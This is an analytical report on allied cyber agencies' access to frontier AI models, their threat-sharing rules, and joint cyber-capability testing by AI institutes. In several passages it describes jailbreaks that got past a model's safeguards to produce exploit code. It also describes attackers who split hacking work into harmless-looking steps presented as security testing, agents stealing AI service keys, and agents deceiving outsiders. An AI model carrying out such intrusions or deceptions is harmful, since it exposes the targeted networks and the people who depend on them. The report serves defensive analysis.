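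The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, gives cyber agencies little new information. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls cover cyber risks, and the companies also promised to stop their models from breaking into systems unintentionally. But each auditor reports to the company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits, and an agency would still be unable to compare the results.

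### Programmes for defenders

Developers also give selected organisations strong models for defensive work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Members get models that Anthropic does not offer to the public. A cyber agency in such a programme can try a model on its own code and networks, which is often more useful than a test score, although the agency learns about the model only through the tasks it sets.

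OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak and says it has provided its cyber models to NATO's Communications and Information Agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI also has a partnership with Australia under Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders.

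According to OpenAI, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. If OpenAI's count is comparable with AISI's, that would be enough for about 4,100 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on the Zero Energy range. But the figure does not show how much safer the networks became. OpenAI also describes some concrete results, including vulnerabilities that ENISA and the Polish team found and the software makers fixed. These are more persuasive, although OpenAI sells the models and chose the examples. OpenAI does not state the terms of access or which versions each agency received, so it is unclear whether the European agencies have models as strong as those AISI tests.

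An agency can also buy access to the public version of a model, but the safeguards on that version interfere with security work. Claude Fable 5, for example, is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an agency testing Fable 5 could easily underestimate what the underlying model can do. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which an agency might not want if its questions concern weaknesses in government networks.

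### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department. It was an export control, a restriction on supplying goods or technology to foreigners.

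Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Under the president's executive order, issued ten days earlier, the voluntary review scheme did not authorise a licensing requirement for new models. The Commerce Department used a different power to withdraw these two models, which were already in use.

The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

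Anthropic called the jailbreak minor. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government did not set out its own evidence in the letter. Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak one day, which would open up a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who feared that the Amazon method was a step towards one would have had a reason to act, though not necessarily to cut off foreigners in particular, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

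The order also affected the NSA, the agency that was supposed to judge such models. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. An American official said that the NSA's red teams, the staff who test its networks by attacking them, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing and could no longer do so. The suspension was still in force on 22 June, when the NSA and its five partner agencies issued their joint statement on frontier AI.

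Among allies, the EU's experience is the best documented. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but it lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It is not publicly known which other allied agencies were using Mythos 5. Because the model had been out for only three days, few can have come to depend on it, and the immediate damage to their work was probably small. The damage to trust was larger, and within a week more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

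Legion, a legal technology start-up, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, SC Magazine UK reported. The lawyer Fiona Phillips told the magazine that export controls on goods such as computer chips usually set out the restrictions in advance so businesses can plan. In this case, businesses had almost no notice. A cyber agency that builds a foreign model into its daily work could also lose access with little warning.

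On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests. His statement left the test for lifting the controls unclear, and the grounds for imposing them had been just as vague.

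Lifting the controls did not restore foreign users' earlier access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for Glasswing's international partners, and gave no date. At least one allied body, AISI, had the model within weeks and was running it in its cyber ranges by 28 July. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on attackers before publication. It made no equivalent promise to allied governments, though it hoped the arrangement could become a template for cooperation between countries.

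### Britain's access

AISI could not count on getting access to every new model before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the next version of Mythos, on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office, responsible for AISI, replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

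Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Later that month, reports emerged that the White House had made such a request to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the White House's explanation: "Because they're American companies". This is a reason for the US to test first, which fits the order of access in the June executive order, but it does not explain why AISI could not test at the same time, as it had with Fable 5.

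The White House then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had a week of early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which is consistent with this report, at least for OpenAI, though the American framework allows up to 30 days.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, believes Britain will lose more access after losing Mythos 5.1. He expects Washington to guard its lead in AI as a security asset, and wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", The Next Web reported. The October reversal counts against a steady decline in access. But within a month British access had depended first on a company's unexplained decision and then on a White House request, neither of which the British government controlled.

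AISI can share its findings more easily than the models themselves. Every ally can read its published reports, and the UK also makes bilateral arrangements. In November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The two countries' cyber agencies would exchange methods for testing cyber abilities. The statement doesn't commit either country to sharing a model, which would in any case need the developer's permission.

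### Duties to report incidents

Some American states have begun to require information that developers otherwise give voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents.

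Cyber agencies will learn less from these reports than the short deadlines suggest. California's definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, such as the theft of a model that leads to someone being hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The July incident at AISI would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the agents deceived outsiders rather than their developer. Discovering that a new model can write zero-day exploits does not count as an incident.

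The reports also do not go straight to a cyber agency. California's office may pass them to the federal government but does not have to, and it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. CISA or the NSA could then inform an ally, but neither state's law entitles a foreign agency to a report. Foreign agencies can still read the safety frameworks that both laws require large developers to publish. Anthropic's voluntary promise to notify the US government of serious jailbreaks is more useful for early warning than either law, but Anthropic can withdraw it.

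### Whether allies need the strongest models

The June suspension intensified a dispute about how much this access matters. In a University of Surrey white paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that attackers and defenders increasingly depend on frontier AI, so relying on foreign models threatens the UK's ability to protect its critical infrastructure. They don't think the UK can match American or Chinese spending on AI, so they look for cheaper ways to keep some freedom of action.

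Australian government departments "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to a Department of Home Affairs advisory quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advisory is binding and requires government bodies to follow the security standards that ASD already sets, which include installing patches promptly and removing features that attackers could use. National auditors have criticised departments for failing to follow these standards.

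The Australian advisory also warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers from days to hours, and that a "vulnerability storm" could bring more flaws than defenders can patch. A department that already installs patches late gains little from a model that finds more flaws to fix. Companion guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends AI for detecting attacks and reducing manual work, but only after the basics are in place, and warns that badly installed AI can add risks.

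This is sound advice for an ordinary department, which mostly runs software that others write, but it works only if the companies that write the software have access to strong models. They need the models to find flaws before attackers do, and if they don't find them, the department has no patch to install. A government that writes its own software needs access for the same reason.

A national agency that has to judge the threat may be misled if it tests only older models. For example, an agency that had tried only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy could have concluded that a hardened network was safe. In Anthropic's comparison after the Amazon report, weaker models did match Fable 5 on the tasks tested, but nobody could have known that without testing both.

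The case for allied access is strongest for the few bodies that test models, write national advice or maintain widely used software, and weak for most government departments. Australia has both the partnership with OpenAI and the advisory. Not every ally needs to test every model itself. A small country could rely on AISI or the NSA if they share their findings soon enough and in enough detail for it to act.

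## How threat information passes between allied agencies

Whether a small country can rely on its allies' findings depends partly on the rules for sharing them, and most of those rules are older than frontier AI. The Five Eyes agencies do not publish the agreements under which they exchange cyber reports, but their marking systems are public. A few documented attacks also give some idea of how reports pass between agencies and where they can be held up.

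### Where a report starts

A victim's report is usually unclassified at first. When the water utility in the earlier example calls its national agency, it hands over login records, suspicious files and the addresses of the computers that contacted it. Analysts call these traces indicators of compromise. Another organisation that finds the same ones in its own records has probably had the same intruder. Before sending them abroad, the agency removes the utility's name and anything else that would identify it, such as server names. The foreign partner mainly needs the indicators and the intruder's method, which can be sent by encrypted email or automatic feed, often in STIX, a common format that the recipient's software can read directly.

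A developer's report of misuse describes which accounts the attacker used, what the attacker asked the model for and what the model did. These are customer records, so privacy law and the developer's own terms limit what it shares. An agency may classify its own analysis of the report, but the developer keeps the original and can publish it.

Agencies classify signals intelligence from the start, because even a trivial fact can reveal whose communications they can read. They share these reports over classified networks. NSA analysts normally replace the names of Americans, including American companies, with a label such as "a US company", and they give similar protection to citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries. A reader who needs the name has to ask for it and explain why.

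How agencies handle the results of a model test depends on who ran it. AISI publishes many of its results, while the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified. The sensitive details in these tests, such as the name of an unreleased model or the prompt that got past its safeguards, belong mostly to the developer.

### Who may read it

A classification level reflects the damage that disclosure could do. In the United States, "secret" means disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and "top secret" means it could cause exceptionally grave damage. A separate release marking determines which countries may see the report. NOFORN prohibits release to any foreigner, and REL TO USA, FVEY allows release to the Five Eyes. An American agency can also name a single country, as in REL TO USA, GBR.

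The agency that produced a report controls where it goes next. If the NSA sends a report to Canada, Canada needs the NSA's permission to give it to Japan or to a Canadian company. Some American reports are also marked ORCON, for "originator controlled", which limits onward distribution even inside the US government. This control makes agencies more willing to share, since they know that a partner will not expose their sources. But getting permission takes time, and attacks can be fast. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning about an AI hacking tool, describes intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

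For unclassified information, agencies and companies use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and those of the organisation's clients who need it |
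| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other water utilities, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is not legally binding, so a sender who catches a recipient leaking can do little except stop sharing information with them. A TLP label also cannot declassify anything. An agency that wants to warn companies about something it learned from secret intelligence has to write a separate, unclassified version.

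### One report in two versions

Suppose that the NSA has been reading traffic from a server that foreign intelligence officers rent, and that it sends its partners this invented report:

> SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY
>
> Since 3 November, officers of a foreign military intelligence unit have run an AI hacking tool from a rented server in Rotterdam. Intercepted messages show that they gave the tool a list of 40 water utilities and let it choose its own methods. On 9 November the tool entered the network of a Canadian water company by sending a password-reset request without a code. We have high confidence in the unit's identity and in the use of AI.

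The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has to ask the NSA for the company's name before it can call the company. It then needs permission to warn the other utilities, and the two agencies agree on this text:

> TLP:AMBER
>
> An attacker is entering water utilities through the password-reset page of their remote login program. The attacker sends a reset request with no code, then logs in as an administrator. Install the latest update today or take the page offline. Search your records since 1 October for reset requests without a code. The attacker probably uses automated tools.

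A utility can act on the second version, but it lacks the server's address, which would be the easiest fact to act on. If dozens of utilities blocked that address on the same afternoon, the officers would guess that someone was watching and move to another server. The NSA would then lose its view of their next target. The earlier search date hides when the surveillance began. The statement about AI is also weaker, because the evidence for the stronger one is in the intercepted messages. A company reading a cautious public warning therefore cannot tell whether the agency is unsure or protecting a source.

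The amber label lets a security firm pass the warning to the utilities it protects, but nobody may post it online. American agencies can save time by writing the secret and shareable versions together, with the shareable text below a "tear line" in the secret report. If the Canadian company had noticed the strange logins and called first, the Cyber Centre could have warned the others the same day without asking the NSA for anything.

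### Recognising an AI-run attack

Most of the public evidence from late 2026 concerns ARTEX, an open-source harness whose developer said it was for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one and sets a goal in ordinary language. The agents then plan and carry out the attack. According to the FBI, attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek, which did not refuse when they described the work as a security test. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of misuse, but copies continued to spread.

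A developer's own records are the best evidence of AI use. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to an espionage campaign against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had split the work into small, harmless-looking steps and told Claude it was doing routine security testing. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reported that the attackers got into a small number of the targets and that Anthropic estimated the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

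Anthropic could see the attackers' requests and Claude's responses, so it did not have to infer from the damage that they had used AI. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has a record of these exchanges. Investigators can sometimes examine the attackers' equipment instead. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 control panels for ARTEX AI agents exposed on the internet. Amazon's decoy systems captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. In the most prominent campaign, the agents stole keys to paid AI services and used them to pay for the search for more.

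A victim usually has only its own records, which are weaker evidence. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the signs the FBI described on 5 December. They include bursts of traffic, several new accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to a server. Attackers can change that label to something like "security-scan". The FBI also listed 102 internet addresses, but warned that cloud companies reassign addresses, so a listed one may now belong to someone harmless.

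The clearest sign that an AI agent ran an attack is how the attacker reacts to failure. An ordinary script sends the same request to thousands of machines and moves on, whereas an agent changes a failed request and tries again within seconds. But a skilled team with good scripts could leave similar records, so the chance that an attack with this sign was AI-run depends on how common AI-run attacks are. Suppose the sign appears in 90% of AI-run attacks and 20% of others. If 10 of every 100 attacks are AI-run, 9 of those and 18 of the others will show the sign, so the chance that AI was responsible is 9 in 27, or 33%. If half of all attacks are AI-run, the chance is 45 in 55, or 82%.

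These percentages are invented, but the share of AI-run attacks seems to be growing. The UK's NCSC observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. That rise makes the sign more trustworthy, provided the NCSC used better evidence than the sign itself to identify those attacks. A trap could provide such evidence. On 24 November, the NCSC suggested planting false credentials or files where no legitimate user would go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

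Detection may get harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google's threat analysts found attackers giving up stealth for speed and leaving plenty of recognisable traces, but that the analysts expect this to change.

Allies also lack a standard way to record that an attacker used AI. Agencies commonly describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each technique a number, and the FBI used it to classify ARTEX's actions. Breaking in through a public-facing application, for example, is T1190 whether a person or a model does it. Anthropic noted that the catalogue does not yet cover an agent that links the stages of an attack and changes course by itself. Anthropic gave the 2025 campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do.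 An ally that received only the list of techniques would have underestimated the attackers.

Anyone can download ARTEX, so its use in an attack does not identify the attacker. Microsoft has linked ARTEX to Chinese and North Korean groups, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Amazon had only moderate confidence that the activity it recorded came from several China-linked groups.

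### Who told whom

Anthropic notified the organisations affected by the 2025 campaign and worked with authorities during a ten-day investigation, but did not publicly name those authorities. It published its findings in mid-November, about two months after detecting the attack. Allied agencies may have heard earlier from Anthropic or the US government, or they may have learned of the attack only when the findings were published.

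The European Commission detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. It was in contact with CERT-EU, which protects the networks of EU institutions, and with the EU's data protection supervisor. On 5 November, CERT-EU publicly warned about ARTEX and reported similar activity against EU bodies, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission acknowledged the attack only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. It described an "AI generated cyber campaign" but would not name the tool or the attackers. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites Politico's report that CERT-EU had identified ARTEX, and describes effects on payroll and medical claims lasting more than ten days.

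The public warning came two weeks after the Commission noticed the attack. CERT-EU may have warned other governments privately before then. The FBI issued its own ARTEX warning on 13 November, but the cases it described were at South Korean financial institutions, where attackers took the data of about 67,000 people, and among customers of the software company ConnectWise. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) notes that the FBI drew on published company research. It is unclear whether the FBI received any information from Brussels.

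Canadian officials noticed unauthorised activity over several weeks in the autumn, and on 25 November the foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system. The government disclosed both on 30 November and said the activity appeared to involve AI-enabled tools. It did not link the activity to the attacks in Europe or Britain, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The next day the defence minister, David McGuinty, confirmed that the attackers had stolen data. Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* reported that he said CSE was working with international partners to investigate and install patches. The public account does not identify the partners or what they received.

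The British evidence of AI use is weaker. After an attack on 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions took down its online welfare and pension services. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" pointed to AI tools, and then said the government was confirming it. His office said only that the speed and nature of the activity "suggested" AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government did not say which agency had made the assessment. The government may have had better evidence in private, but speed alone cannot distinguish an AI agent from a well-written script. The department was working with the NCSC and the government's cyber coordination centre, and no public account mentions a foreign partner.

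The clearest public sign of cross-border sharing is CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 30 November, the same day as the Canadian disclosure. It reports numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools in US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It credits the Canadian Cyber Centre as a contributor and links to warnings from Canada, the UK's NCSC and the FBI. The credit shows that the two agencies worked together on the text, but Canada could have supplied anything from attack records to a few corrections. The links show only that CISA's staff had read the other agencies' warnings.

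CISA, the Canadian government and the NCSC all concluded that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster. The agencies may have seen the same evidence, so these are not necessarily three independent findings. CISA's alert also refers readers to research by Google and Microsoft, companies that can see attacks on customers in many countries at once. An ally can often learn more, and sooner, from a company's public report than from another government's.

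Governments have been slower to name the attackers. *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* (Hindustan Times) cites a New York Times report that US officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China of using ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. The agencies had not confirmed this publicly, and China denied it. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI's notice of 5 December named no attackers. A secret version for the Five Eyes might well have named them, as in the invented example.

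### Laws, staff and conflicting interests

Much of what US agencies could tell allies comes from American companies, and the law that encourages those companies to share is about to expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat data with the government or each other. They must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The law lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September and later to 11 December.

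A defence bill that the House has passed would extend the US cyber information-sharing law to 2035 and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time. In early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech. If the law lapsed again, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would have more reason to hold a report back or review it for longer, which could leave US agencies with less to pass on to allies.

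CISA also has fewer people to handle the reports. Its staff fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 a year later, and it still had only an acting director when the six agencies signed their joint statement in June 2026. The cuts probably affect sharing with allies' civilian agencies and companies more than exchanges of secret intelligence, which the NSA handles. No public figures show whether CISA's warnings to allies became slower or fewer.

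Agencies' confidentiality promises to developers can limit what they share with allies, especially test results. If the nondisclosure rules under the June executive order stop the NSA from naming a model, it might tell an ally only that "a frontier model" can break into a certain kind of network. The ally would not know whether its own ministries use that model, or whether an open-weight model of similar ability already exists.

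Finally, the partners sometimes want different things from the same information. GCHQ, ASD and CSE can all carry out operations against foreign systems, as can the US military's Cyber Command, which works closely with the NSA, but CISA has no such role. If the British want to warn their hospitals about an attacker's server while the Americans are still gathering intelligence from inside it, whoever collected the information decides under the rule on originator control.

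### "Deep and transparent"

In the June 2026 statement published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the heads of the six agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent". They said the way they share threat information is critical to collective security, but gave no figures, rules or examples. By "transparent", they may have meant open with each other, not necessarily with the public.

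Outsiders can check which agencies sign or contribute to a publication, when it appears and whether its advice matches what other agencies publish. They cannot see how many secret reports the partners exchange, how long it takes to get permission to share them or how often a partner refuses. The attacks of November 2026 would be a good test of how well this sharing works. By the end of the month Canada had been seeing unauthorised activity for several weeks, and the British department was attacked on the 26th. If Canada had already sent its indicators to London, the department could have searched for them, although the attackers may have been different. Neither government has disclosed whether Canada sent them before the attack.

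Official watchdogs can examine such exchanges and sometimes publish their findings. In January 2016, the commissioner who reviewed CSE's work reported that the agency had given its Five Eyes partners metadata, such as records of who contacted whom, without properly hiding Canadians' identifying details. CSE had discovered the problem itself and stopped sending the data about two years before the public learned of it.

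## How AI institutes test models jointly

AI institutes cooperate much more openly than intelligence services do. Public bodies from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops common methods for testing AI models. Between November 2024 and July 2025, its members published three joint exercises, and the third included a test of models' cyber abilities.

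### The network and its members

The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country outside it. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) calls the members "technical organisations". Most are AI institutes or similar government offices, not cyber agencies. For the second exercise, for example, Australia used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

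The members changed the name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes a narrower task, the science of measurement. The narrower task may make agreement easier, since countries that disagree about which risks matter can still agree on how to count a model's successes.

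The United States founded the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, but it is the only member missing from the named participants in both the second and the third exercises. No public explanation exists. As far as is publicly known, the US, which has the strongest models, contributed code and guidance but no test runs. CAISI, the US institute, wrote the version of one benchmark that testers used in the third exercise. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

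### The third exercise

The nine other members released a summary of the third exercise on 17 July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver, and a full report followed as a paper in January 2026. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested models in nine languages. Members with speakers of each language translated the tasks and checked the answers, and Kenya wrote new fraud tasks. One practical reason to test jointly is that few institutes could check answers in both Farsi and Kiswahili.

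The UK led the cybersecurity strand. AISI, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names the two models only as Model E and Model F. Both were openly available, so each tester could run the same models without asking a developer for early access.

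The testers used two public sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks. InterCode has 79 tasks, in which a model runs code, sees the result and tries again. One InterCode task is to break RSA, a common encryption method, three times. These puzzles are marked automatically, which removes one source of disagreement between countries. In the Singaporean strand, by contrast, two AI models acted as markers, and they disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time.

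Each model normally had ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | What the institutes tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million per attempt | Almost no extra successes at the higher limit |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell until about the fifth attempt |
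| Temperature, the randomness of the output | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F changed little |
| Tools | Removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools | Slightly fewer successes, many more tokens |
| Prompts | Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |

The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any of these settings. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on InterCode but only 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. A country would have reported both models as fairly capable if it had used only InterCode, but as weak if it had used only Cybench.

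The institutes studied the token limit by counting how many finished runs would have succeeded under smaller limits. Both models' success rates had mostly levelled off before one million tokens. Model E used its whole allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but the records show that it often repeated the same plan after it had failed, so a higher limit might not have helped. Model F was more likely to stop early, and the institutes had no Cybench results for it at the higher limit.

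The models coped well when they lost a tool. When the institutes removed the Python tool, for example, the models ran Python from the command line instead, although on InterCode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. Python itself was still on the machine, so this was a mild test of resourcefulness.

A joint test can easily mislead. As the institutes raised the temperature on InterCode, Model E tried many more different commands, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because its settings, unlike Model E's, also excluded the least likely tokens. The list of key findings swaps the two models, naming Model F as the one that did worse. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats the swap, so an institute that read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

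Faults in the test machines also affected the scores. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts and similar faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Another scan flagged missing internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard InterCode tasks, so some of them may have been hard only because of the setup.

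Seah and colleagues wanted to find out which details of a test affect its result, not to rank models, and the faults alone would make a ranking doubtful. The network began studying the effect of test details in its pilot exercise of November 2024, when members ran one model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The earlier exercises showed that small changes in method could greatly affect results. In the third, several changes hardly affected the results for these two models, so institutes need not agree on every setting.

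### Why five attempts seemed enough

Uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts. A likely reason is that extra attempts reduce the effect of luck within each task but not the effect of luck in the choice of tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of all attempts on a benchmark of 79 tasks. The total variance of a single attempt is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If differences in difficulty between tasks account for 0.15 of that, luck within each task accounts for the other 0.09. With n attempts per task, the standard error of the average, a measure of its likely distance from the true value, is:

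√((0.15 + 0.09/n) / 79)

One attempt per task gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, five give 4.6, and ten give 4.5. Going from five attempts to ten barely reduces the error, so an institute with money left over should add tasks instead. The split of the variance in this example is invented, but the error levels off like this whenever tasks differ a lot in difficulty.

### One result, several scores

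On 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks (49%), Model E succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Model F did the same on 45 tasks (57%). For about half the benchmark, then, whether a task counts as solved depends on how the testers combine the attempts, and this affects the model's score.

Institutes that test the same model on the same task can report different scores if they measure success differently. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, an institute that reports average success gives it 0.30. Another institute may give full credit if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, a measure called pass@10. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the model's expected score is about 0.97. A third institute may require success in more than half of ten attempts, which lowers the expected score to about 0.05.

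The choice of measure can change which of two models looks stronger. For example, Model X might have a 30% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, while Model Y always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Model | Average success | At least one success in ten | More than half of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Model Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

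A government that compares average success rates would worry more about Model Y, while one that compares pass@10 would worry more about Model X. Pass@10 is a better measure of the risk from an attacker who can retry unnoticed. The average is more informative if the first failure sets off an alarm, because it gives the chance that a single attempt works.

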